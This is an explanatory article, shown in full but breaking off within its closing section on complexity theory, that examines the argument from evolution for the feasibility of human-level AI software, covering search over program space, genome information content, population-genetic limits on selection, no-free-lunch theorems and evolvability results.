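# How hard is it to find human-level software? The argument from evolution and the objection that humans are a fluke

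## What is the argument from evolution?

The argument from evolution holds that human engineers can probably build human-level artificial intelligence (AI), because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, which engineers have. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have discussed the argument since the 1970s, mainly because it bears on the software, the part of the problem that is hardest to measure.

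### Hardware and software

Even a computer as powerful as a human brain needs the right program to do anything intelligent. Human-level software is software that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters can extrapolate hardware progress from a long record of speeds and prices, but they have no similar record for estimating how far away human-level software is. Any forecast of human-level AI therefore includes an assumption, stated or not, about how hard that software is to find.

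Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, blamed the hardware in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He judged the computers of the day to be a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a response to a related essay, is unsigned, but its file name includes the initials of the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy. Its author saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power.

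The same dispute came back two decades later. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998) that if a lack of knowledge limits a field, there is no particular reason to expect AI ability in it to track computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers took a similar view in 2010, when he called software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI. If Hanson and Chalmers are right, the difficulty of finding the program may account for most of the uncertainty in a forecast.

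### Searching among programs

Program space is the set of all possible programs. It includes every possible setting of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how the network responds to an input. A search is any procedure that tries out programs and uses the results to determine which to try next. Natural selection and an engineer's trial and error are both searches.

How long a search takes depends on the size of the space and on the feedback from each trial. Suppose a device has 20 on-off switches and works at only one of their 2^20 (about a million) settings. If the device does nothing until every switch is right, the only method is to try settings one after another, up to about a million times. Now suppose a dial shows how many switches are in the correct position. Anyone can then flip one switch at a time and keep each flip that raises the reading, which takes at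 most 21 readings including the first.

An intermediate case is a device with its switches in blocks of five, where each block has a lamp that lights when all five are set correctly. Each block has 32 possible settings, so four blocks take at most 128 trials. The difference in trials between the cases grows quickly as switches are added.

| Feedback from the device | Most trials needed, 20 switches | Most trials needed, 40 switches |
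|---|---|---|
| None until every switch is right | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |
| A lamp for each block of five | 128 | 256 |
| A dial that counts correct switches | 21 | 41 |

A fitness landscape gives each possible design a height according to how well it performs. Designs that differ by one small change are neighbours. Hill-climbing means keeping each small change that helps and discarding the rest. It works well where the ground slopes steadily up towards the best design, as with the dial, but gives no guidance where the ground is flat except for a single spike. It can also lead away from the best design. Suppose the reading rose as more switches went off, although the only working setting had them all on. A hill-climber would finish with every switch off, and no single flip would improve the reading.

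Moravec made much the same point about design in general. The number of possibilities a designer must examine usually grows exponentially with the number of components. If the designer builds subassemblies first and then combines them, the number grows exponentially only with the size of each stage. The total effort rises roughly in proportion to the number of stages, plus a little more for overall planning, but the result will probably use more parts than an optimal design. According to Moravec, evolution also worked this way, building atoms into amino acids, then proteins, cells, organs and animals.

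### Moravec and the comparison with flight

Moravec based his version of the evolutionary argument on this. He argued that biological evolution and human technology need the same search effort to find a design, so if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". Since intelligent animals exist, he concluded that people could build intelligent machines in about the same time as other technological accomplishments.

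Moravec illustrated the argument with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible for heavier-than-air bodies long before people managed it. He also compared computing power to an aircraft's engine. Flight is extremely hard without an adequate ratio of power to weight, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-driven aircraft, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Within a few decades of the first successes, aircraft far surpassed biological flight.

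The comparison is good evidence that something is possible, since one bird is enough to show that flight is, but it is weaker evidence of how difficult something is. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, while human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth, so there is more reason to think that flight is easy to evolve than that human-level intelligence is. But a long evolutionary history does not by itself mean that engineers face an equally long search. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary doubter who points out that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and asks why anyone expects to do it quickly. People built aeroplanes with far fewer trials. Flight is only one case, though, and Moravec picked it knowing how it had turned out.

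Moravec later put more weight on the route that evolution took. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) proposed building robots of gradually increasing ability. He argued that natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, and that artificial intelligence can do the same more easily because the history of vertebrate nervous systems serves as a guide. In terms of the switch example, Moravec thought the fitness landscape had a slope that engineers could follow.

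### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long. By AI he meant artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human. He concluded that such AI will exist before long unless there are "defeaters", his term for disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. He supported the second premise by observing that evolution requires no prior intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to work much faster.

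Chalmers thought the argument made a prima facie case, and he listed ways to resist it. One could argue that evolution had help from a superintelligence or from processes that no machine can replicate. Evolutionary history might also be too complex to duplicate, or might have involved an enormous amount of luck. To weaken these objections, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that the argument starts from the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence in that way.

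The revision makes the second premise easier to accept, but it does not resolve the objection from luck. A critic who thinks human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke now rejects the first premise instead of the second. The revision does at least show where the disagreement lies.

### The two versions that Shulman and Bostrom separated

Two years later, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the argument in the most detail yet, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They noticed that the argument's proponents leave open whether engineers would copy evolution's method, so they distinguished two arguments.

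The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as indirect evidence. Blind evolution solved the problem, so the problem cannot be too hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method or other. It has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, then the task is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, then engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
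4. If engineers do not face extreme difficulty, they will probably succeed before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom regard the first step as well established and are willing to grant the fourth, so the argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 3. Step 2, the non-hardness premise, is that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Step 3, the engineering premise, is that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.

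The engineering premise is easy to overlook because engineers seem obviously cleverer than natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in AI researchers has to rest on evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, since otherwise the argument is partly circular. But someone who expects researchers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need evidence that this one is easier. The argument is therefore of most interest to a reader who thinks engineers can roughly keep up with evolution but doubts that they can solve every problem.

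The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the more successful ones with random variations, and repeats the process over many generations. This second argument keeps steps 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with a claim about computers:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, then the task is non-hard for evolutionary processes.
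3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to run genetic algorithms that recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our evolutionary past.

It follows that people will be able to evolve human-level systems on computers. They could do this without understanding how intelligence works, but they would have to pay for the computation. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Estimates vary so widely that authors usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Shulman and Bostrom judged a straightforward simulation of evolution to be far out of reach. They had no estimate of how much computation engineers could save by searching more cleverly, so they relied instead on the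 argument from problem difficulty. Both arguments depend on the non-hardness premise, so a successful objection to it would weaken both.

### Possible, feasible and near

Discussions of the argument often run three conclusions together.

The weakest claim is that human-level AI is possible. Human brains show that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, and if the brain is a kind of machine, another machine could in principle do what it does. This holds even if human intelligence evolved by extraordinary luck, because a single example is enough to show that something is possible.

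A stronger conclusion is that human-level AI is feasible, meaning that engineers could find the software with resources they might realistically have. This conclusion requires the non-hardness premise and the engineering premise, because a program may be possible but beyond the reach of any practical search.

The strongest conclusion drawn from the argument is that human-level AI is near. The evolutionary record doesn't show when it will arrive, and the argument's proponents have given very different estimates. Moravec wrote in the 1970s that the hardware gap could close in ten years and that human equivalence might come "by the next decade". Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said in 2010 that its arrival within three decades would surprise him.

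*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, treats feasibility and timing separately. Language models wrote most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised their drafts. Its dates come from expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. The evolutionary argument appears in an appendix, as a common argument for feasibility that needs careful handling. However, a relative of the argument from evolutionary algorithms does influence the dates, because one influential forecasting model described in the review uses the amount of computation performed over the course of natural selection as a reference point. Sarma and colleagues also note that "near" is ambiguous, since a capability may exist inside one company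 well before people use it widely, and longer still before it changes the economy.

### Two scenarios for the evolution of intelligence

To test the non-hardness premise, Shulman and Bostrom described two ways the world might be. The first, Non-hard Intelligence, resembles the device with a dial. In this scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains capable of human-level intelligence. Many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life.

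In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one, and succeeds on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life (an illustrative figure). At those odds, anyone who tried to rerun evolution on computers would have to simulate about 10^1000 planets to expect one success.

However, human existence looks the same in both scenarios. Nobody is present to observe the planets where intelligence failed to evolve, so every evolved civilisation, however rare, will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. *Observer selection effects*, a text from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, lists lucky events that may have made humanity possible, including a stabilising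 moon and an unlikely chemical coincidence that produced cells, and notes that every intelligent species in the universe would have the same coincidences in its past. Sarma and colleagues write that observers see identical evidence whether intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 Earth-like planets or on 1 in 10^1000. Philosophers disagree about what observers should conclude from this evidence, and the two leading rules for such cases, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), give conflicting answers.

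## How large is program space, and how could evolution search it?

Program space is too large to search by guessing. A computer stores a program as a string of bits (zeros and ones), and there are 2^n strings of length n. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so there are about 10^2,400,000 possible programs of that size, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

But the length of a random search depends only on the fraction of programs that would do the job. If the fraction is 2^-k, a random search takes about 2^k tries on average, whatever the value of n. In effect, k is the number of bits that have to be right. A device with a million switches is easy to set if only ten of them matter, because it takes about 1,000 random tries on average. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would need about 40,000 years for k = 100, and about 40 million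 years for k = 110.

Neural networks illustrate the difference between n and k. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, and each weight takes 16 bits. Reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour, so one working setting of the weights gives about 10^2567 others. This lowers k by only about 8,500 bits out of 32 million.

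### Running every program at once

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a systematic alternative to random guessing. He recalls being excited by Andrei Kolmogorov's work on defining the complexity of information, and he noticed that similar constructions gave an algorithm that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem.

The method, now known as Levin search or universal search, works on problems where a proposed answer is quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel but gives shorter programs more of the computer's time. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a share of 2^-l(p). No program in the language can be the beginning of a longer one, so the shares add up to at most 1. If p needs t(p) steps to produce an answer and check it, the search finds that answer after about 2^l(p) × t(p) steps.

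For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, this comes to about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can perform in seconds. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, it comes to about 10^33 steps. For a program of 10 megabytes, the factor 2^l(p) alone is about 10^24,000,000. Theorists can call this factor a constant because it stays the same as the problems get larger, but no physical computer could perform that many steps. A later variant reduces the factor to 5 but adds a fixed number of steps for searching through mathematical proofs, which is also too many for any physical computer.

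Levin search also requires a quick way to check whether a program works, and we have no such check for human-level intelligence. A program that learns might need months of experience before anyone could tell whether it was any good.

A searcher can also divide its time according to any probabilities P(p) it assigns to programs, whatever their length, provided the probabilities add up to no more than 1. It will then find program p after about t(p)/P(p) steps, so good guesses about which programs are promising shorten the search. When tasks arrive in a sequence, the searcher can raise the probability of programs that resemble earlier solutions. Evolution does something comparable, since each new organism is a slightly altered copy of organisms that already worked.

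### What blind trials could have achieved

The computer scientist Eric Baum applied this kind of counting to biology in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, and argued that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

In powers of two, Baum's range is about 2^100 to 2^133. If every creature had been an independent random guess, together they could have fixed only about 100 to 133 bits. DNA is written in four chemical letters, each worth two bits, so 133 bits is about 66 letters. A typical gene needs more than a thousand letters to specify its protein, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters, enough to hold about 6 billion bits.

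The comparison is even more lopsided for single lineages. Whales descend from dog-sized land mammals that lived around 50 million years ago. If the population averaged a million over ten million generations, the lineage contained about 10^13 animals. Counting each animal as one blind guess, that is enough to fix about 43 bits.

Many of the 6 billion bits could be different without harm, but even if only one in a hundred matters, 60 million must be right. Evolution must have relied on structure in the fitness landscape, meaning that partial successes existed and led to better designs.

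Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum leaves out the possibility of many planets. This matters for the non-hardness premise, but extra planets do little to make blind guessing more plausible. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, evolution succeeds on 1 planet in 10^1000, which is as unlikely as guessing about 3,300 bits correctly. One or two genes contain that much information, so even in this scenario nearly all of the genome must have come from gradual improvement. Luck of this kind could explain one or more jumps across gaps that gradual improvement could not cross. Baum's calculation therefore rules out blind guessing as an explanation of the whole genome, but is compatible with human intelligence having depended on an extremely unlikely step.

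### Where the structure could come from

The most familiar source is cumulative selection, which keeps each improvement and builds on it. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this in the 1980s with a program that evolved a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, using 26 letters and the space. There are about 10^40 strings of that length, as many as the creatures in Baum's upper estimate, but the program needed only a few dozen generations because it kept the string closest to the target in each one. However, Dawkins had written the target into the program, which rewarded every correct character. The demonstration shows that selection can search quickly when each step toward a target is rewarded, but not whether that condition holds in nature.

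Reuse also shortens the description of a design. A design made of ten copies of a 1,000-bit module takes about 1,000 bits to specify, plus a little for the arrangement, instead of 10,000. Genomes often reuse parts. Mutations sometimes duplicate a whole gene, and the copy can then take on a new function while the original keeps its old one. Much of the cerebral cortex likewise consists of broadly similar circuits repeated many times.

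Genomes can also make useful variation more likely. If a mutation lengthens an animal's leg, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit during development, so a single change to the DNA produces a leg that works. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, points out that every organism encodes its body indirectly in this way, through a network of genes that regulate other genes. He also cites early experiments in which programs evolved modular neural networks. The programs solved harder problems, and much faster, when they encoded the networks indirectly than when they listed every part separately.

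Lineages whose genomes vary in useful ways should adapt faster, so selection may improve the genetic encoding, a process biologists call the evolution of evolvability. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Baum similarly thought that the genome's organisation provides a valuable representation for evolutionary search. If he was right, some of the work that produced human intelligence happened long before there were brains, and a count that starts with the first nervous systems would leave it out.

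The last source is a bias towards simple outputs. A fair coin has a 2^-1000 chance of producing 1,000 zeros in a row. A randomly generated computer program has a much better chance, because the instruction "print zero a thousand times" might take only 100 bits, which would make the probability about 2^-100. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2018 that many maps from inputs to outputs have this property, including the map from RNA sequences to folded shapes. They gave an upper limit on the probability that a random input produces the output x:

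P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K(x) is the approximate length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Complicated outputs are therefore always rare. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that small neural networks with random weights have a similar bias and mostly compute simple functions.

This bias could make the search far easier than the size of the space suggests, because random variation would produce orderly designs more often than disorderly ones. But it helps only to the extent that useful designs are simple, and nobody knows whether any program with human-level intelligence is simple in this sense. Some simple outputs are also rare, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

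### How fast selection gains information

Where a slope does exist, population genetics gives a way to calculate how fast a population climbs it. The physicist David MacKay analysed an idealised case in his 2003 textbook on information theory. Each individual has G genes, each either good or bad. Fitness is the number of good genes, and f is the fraction that are good. In every generation the parents produce twice as many children as the population can hold, and only the fitter half survive.

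Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with some random mutations. Mutations create the differences that selection needs, but once more than half the genes are good, most mutations do harm. At the mutation rate that best balances these effects, the population gains about 1/(8(f − ½)) good genes per generation, where f is the fraction of genes that are good. This approximation holds when f is clearly above ½, and the gain is usually about one bit per generation.

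With sexual reproduction, a child inherits each gene at random from one of its two parents. This shuffling creates large differences between children without lowering their average fitness, so selection has much more variation to act on. The fitness gain per generation is about 0.62 × √(G f(1 − f)), which grows with the square root of the number of genes, G.

| | Without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|
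| Gain per generation, for G = 100 million and f = ¾ | about 0.5 bits | about 2,700 bits |
| Generations from half good to all good | about G | about 2.5 × √G |
| The same, for G = 100 million | about 100 million | about 25,000 |

MacKay's results depend on a large population and on the assumption that each gene contributes separately to fitness. Real genes often work only in combination, and shuffling them can break up good combinations. His model also uses the easiest possible fitness landscape, equivalent to the dial in the earlier switch example.

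Other writers have argued for much tighter limits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined parents who have 16 children, of whom 2 survive to reproduce. Going from 16 children to 2 takes three halvings, so he counted this as 3 bits of selection pressure and treated it as evolution's speed limit.

The two calculations differ partly because they count different things. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit that does not require genes to act separately. A population of N individuals can gain at most N × C bits of information per generation without sex, and 2N × C where selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal the individuals' reproductive success is. If half the population leaves no offspring and the rest all reproduce equally well, C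 is 1 bit. A population of 10,000 could then gain at most 20,000 bits per generation with sex, because selection acts on every individual and not just once on the whole population.

Selection rarely comes close to this ceiling. Hledík and colleagues found that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on many genes at once. Forcing a single variant through the population in one generation yields only one bit for each unit of C, compared with up to N bits under weak selection. They think this is why earlier calculations, which left out chance, gave such strict limits.

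The disagreement affects estimates of how much selection could have added to the human genome since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, perhaps 7 million years ago. That is 280,000 generations at 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only about 35 kilobytes, so whatever separates human from ape intelligence would have to be a small addition to what was already there. The more general limit allows far more. Neither limit shows whether a smooth path led to human intelligence, because both cap only how fast selection can add information when there are gradual improvements to select.

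### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness landscape, as long as they never test the same design twice. On that average, hill-climbing does no better than guessing or deliberately moving downhill. Given such results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, one might doubt that any search method finds good designs because of how it searches.

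A device with two switches shows why. It has four settings, and if each can be good or bad, there are 16 possible landscapes. If a searcher tests one setting and finds it good, eight landscapes remain, and each untested setting is good in four of them. The searcher has therefore learned nothing about where to look next, and the same holds for a device of any size.

The theorems do not settle how hard it is to find intelligence, because they average over all possible landscapes, and almost all of those are noise. With 20 switches there are 2^1,048,576 landscapes of this good-or-bad kind. Listing all the values of one takes 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one in 2^48,000 can be described in a million bits or fewer. Real landscapes come from physics and chemistry, where similar things tend to behave similarly. Most single-letter mutations, for example, leave an organism alive and much as it was.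 If evolution's landscape had been a typical one, natural selection would have done no better than the blind trials in Baum's calculation.

The theorems still weaken the evolutionary argument somewhat, because they imply that a search method succeeds only when it suits the landscape. Evolution's success is therefore evidence about genomes, and it doesn't necessarily carry over to other ways of writing programs. Flipping random bits in ordinary compiled software usually crashes it or leaves its behavior unchanged, and very rarely improves it. Engineers have to find their own representation in which small changes are informative.

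### How long is the target program?

The genome sets a rough upper limit on the size of the innate part of human intelligence. A fertilised egg develops into a person who can learn to speak and reason, and the inherited instructions for this fit into 6 billion bits. In a review of Baum's book, Palermo (2020) converts this to at most 750 megabytes and adds that Baum put the genome's effective content at about 10 megabytes.

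In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring up a brain rather than a list of every connection, a restriction he called the genomic bottleneck. Whether these rules mainly build a general learner or ready-made skills is a separate dispute.

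It is less certain how much of the genome counts. Hledík and colleagues say that the genome probably contains far less information than it could hold, since much of the sequence is partly random. They measure the information in a sequence by how much it could vary if evolution ran again under the same conditions, with less variation meaning more information. By this definition, selection stores 2n bits when it fixes n letters precisely, which is close to what k measured in the random search.

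Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection currently preserves about 8% of the human genome, based on how slowly those DNA letters change. Most genes are active somewhere in the brain, but only about one in eight is noticeably more active there than in other tissues. Applying that fraction to the preserved letters gives a crude estimate of the brain-specific part, about 1% of the genome.

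| What is counted | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter of the genome | 6 billion | 750 |
| Letters that selection preserves (about 8%) | about 490 million | about 60 |
| Letters that code for proteins (about 1.5%) | about 90 million | about 11 |
| Baum's estimate of effective content | about 80 million | about 10 |
| One-eighth of the preserved letters | about 60 million | about 8 |

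The rows overlap, and the last is little more than a guess, because a gene that is active everywhere may still be essential to the brain. Two bits per letter is an overestimate, since selection often tolerates more than one letter at a position. Even so, the table suggests that the innate part of human intelligence is no longer than many ordinary programs. An adult mind contains much more, but that comes from experience, and a machine would need something to learn from too.

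### Two objections to the genome as a measure

The first objection is that a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the cell already contains membranes, energy supplies and the machinery for making proteins. The genome also doesn't have to specify what happens through physics alone, such as the folding of each protein into shape. In computing terms, the genome is a program for an extremely complex machine, and the program's length doesn't include the machine's complexity.

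A standard result in computer science is that changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. For a genome, though, the translator might have to include a good deal of chemistry. If intelligence depends on how neurons signal and change their connections, and most of the chemistry is just one way of building neurons, engineers can leave most of it out and the translator may add little. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it would add, so the ceiling of 750 megabytes, which is firm for DNA, is much less certain for computer code.

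Another reason raw genome length is a poor guide is that the amount of DNA in a species does not track its complexity. Hannun mentions this observation, which is known as the C-value paradox. An onion, for example, has about five times as much DNA as a human.

The second objection is more serious for the evolutionary argument. A program can be short and still be extremely hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, but guessing it may take up to 2^256 tries, because a key that is nearly right works no better than one that is completely wrong. Palermo describes the genome as massively compressed compared with the process that produced it. Compression of this kind can take a great deal of computation, and we can't tell how much from the length of the result.

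Length does set an upper limit on a blind search, which needs at most 2^l attempts to try every program of l bits. For 8 megabytes that limit is around 10^19,000,000, which is too large to be of practical use to a forecaster. Finding a short program might take a modest number of trials if a smooth path leads to it, but one of the same length without such a path could be impossible for any civilisation to find. An estimate of how hard human-level software is to find therefore has to come mainly from the shape of the landscape around it, and we can learn very little about that shape from the length of the genome.

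## Does complexity theory show that the search is intractable?

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Its theorems separate fitness landscapes that a search can cross in a reasonable time from those that it cannot. No theorem so far shows that human-level software is intractable to find, because each one covers a large class of searches and evolution only had to complete one. Some researchers still draw pessimistic conclusions from these theorems, and one group claims to have proved that building human-like AI is intractable.

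### Hard problems and the worst case

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3. An exponential number of steps, such as 2^n, soon becomes much larger. For n = 100, n^3 is a million steps, which a laptop performs in a fraction of a second, while 2^n is about 10^30. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

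*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of colouring a map with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. Someone could quickly translate any scheduling task, such as fitting dental appointments around meetings and school hours, into a map, and then translate the colouring back into a schedule. A fast method for colouring every map would therefore also solve every scheduling task. Computer scientists call this kind of translation a reduction.

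A problem is NP-hard if every problem whose solutions are quick to check reduces to it. Map colouring and scheduling are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, although nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the common belief is right, it means that no method colours every map quickly, but a particular map may still be easy. If the areas lie in a single row, for example, two alternating crayons are enough, however long the row is. For any one map that has a solution, there is a program that just prints the solution immediately, although someone still has to find that program.

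### What selection can evolve

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant used these ideas to study which mechanisms can evolve by natural selection in populations of realistic size and in a realistic amount of time, without any unlikely event.

In his model, an organism senses n conditions, each of which is either present or absent, and a circuit turns them into a yes-or-no response, such as whether to make a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination of conditions x. The performance of a circuit r is its correlation with f:

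Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here f and r are +1 for yes and −1 for no, and D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. A perfect circuit scores 1, and one that does no better than a coin flip scores 0. In each generation the population tests a polynomial number of mutants, each on a polynomial number of experiences. It adopts a mutant that does clearly better than the current circuit or, if there is none, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if, from any starting circuit, this process almost always comes within a small error ε of a perfect score in a number of generations polynomial in n and 1/ε.

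Suppose the best response is yes only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. A circuit that always responds yes is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Requiring condition 1 reduces this to 3/8, adding condition 2 reduces it to 1/8, and adding condition 3 removes the remaining errors. Because each step reduces errors, selection can build the circuit one condition at a time. Valiant proved that functions of this kind, called monotone conjunctions, are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

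Now suppose the best response depends on whether an odd number of certain conditions are present. Any two different functions of this kind, called parity functions, agree on exactly half of all combinations, so a circuit that computes the wrong parity scores 0, even if it is wrong about only one condition. There are 2^n parity functions, and all but the right one score 0, so selection has no improvements to follow. Valiant showed that the class is not evolvable under any representation. Selection fails because it receives only a total score. A learner who can examine individual cases can find the right parity quickly, because each case supplies an equation and the equations are quick to solve.

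According to *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011), Vitaly Feldman made this connection with learning exact in 2008 by proving that evolution in Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted form of statistical learning. The learner never sees individual examples and only gets estimates of how well a proposed answer correlates with the correct one.

The restriction is severe. Even conjunctions cannot evolve if a mechanism has to evolve no matter how common each combination of conditions is, as *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) notes. But this depends on how selection scores mistakes. Linear threshold functions add up weighted inputs and respond when the total is high enough, roughly as a single artificial neuron does. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) shows that they can evolve under any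 distribution if selection penalizes large errors disproportionately more than small ones and a clear margin separates the yes cases from the no cases.

A polynomial search also isn't necessarily practical. In Valiant's proof for conjunctions, the number of experiences grows as (n/ε)^6. For 100 conditions and an error of 0.1, that comes to about 10^18 trials of each mutant, ignoring constant factors. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

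Valiant thought that complex organisms evolved in stages. Once some simple circuits exist, their outputs can serve as inputs to a second layer, and so on. Circuits of any complexity can evolve this way as long as each layer is useful on its own. He called this evolvable target pursuit. No stage requires luck, but Valiant attributed the supply of reachable targets to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and earlier stages. Luck could therefore still decide the outcome, because intelligence might never evolve on a planet where some crucial layer was never useful.

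### How long it takes to find a new gene

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long a population takes to find a DNA sequence with a new function. In their basic model, the population reproduces asexually and tries one mutation at a time. Any sequence close enough to an ideal one performs the function. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random until it reaches one that works.

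The result is a sharp threshold in how closely a sequence must match the ideal one. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches at about a quarter of its positions. If the function requires a better match than that, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Otherwise, it is polynomial.

The expected time is exponential because drift pulls the population back towards a typical sequence. Suppose the function requires half the letters to be right, and the population has 49% right. A random mutation then spoils a correct letter 49% of the time and repairs a wrong one only 17% of the time, because two of the three possible changes to a wrong letter leave it wrong. Starting a few steps from the target therefore doesn't make the expected time polynomial.

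The average bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long. Only about one sequence in 10^64 of that length matches a given sequence in at least half its positions. Bacteria dividing every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would have had fewer than 10^14 generations. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that a polynomial number of independent populations doesn't make the search tractable if they start far from the target. Sex speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence, and even an exponential number of targets may not be enough if they are scattered at random.

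They proposed a way round the barrier, which they call a regeneration process. Gene duplication can repeatedly copy an existing gene that is only k mutations from the target, where k does not grow with the length of the gene. Most copies mutate away from the target, but a few mutate straight to it. For a gene of 1,000 letters that is two mutations from a single target sequence, the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is about 1 in 4.5 million. A large population that keeps producing copies can make that many attempts. In this model, evolution finds a new function quickly if it has already solved a similar problem.

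Both the barrier and the escape depend on how useful sequences are arranged. The barrier arises because the fitness landscape is flat around the target, and the escape requires new functions to lie close to old ones. Some functions may also be so common that a large random sample contains them. Chatterjee and colleagues mention a 1990s experiment that isolated a new ribozyme (an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction) from a pool of random sequences. They doubt that this method could work for long sequences.

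### Landscapes whose peaks are out of reach

Evolution may take too long to find a good design even when beneficial mutations are always available. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev, who applies computer science to biology, argued that computational complexity can prevent evolution from reaching even a local peak, meaning a design that no single mutation improves. Some of his fitness landscapes have only one peak, so a population can't get stuck on a lower one. But a population that adopts one beneficial mutation at a time may still have to pass through exponentially many intermediate designs to reach it.

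For more rugged landscapes he reaches the stronger conclusion that no evolutionary process, including those that sometimes move downhill, can reliably find a local peak in polynomial time. This holds even when each gene's effect on fitness depends on only two other genes. The theorem assumes that a standard family of local search problems has no fast general algorithm, which is widely believed but unproven.

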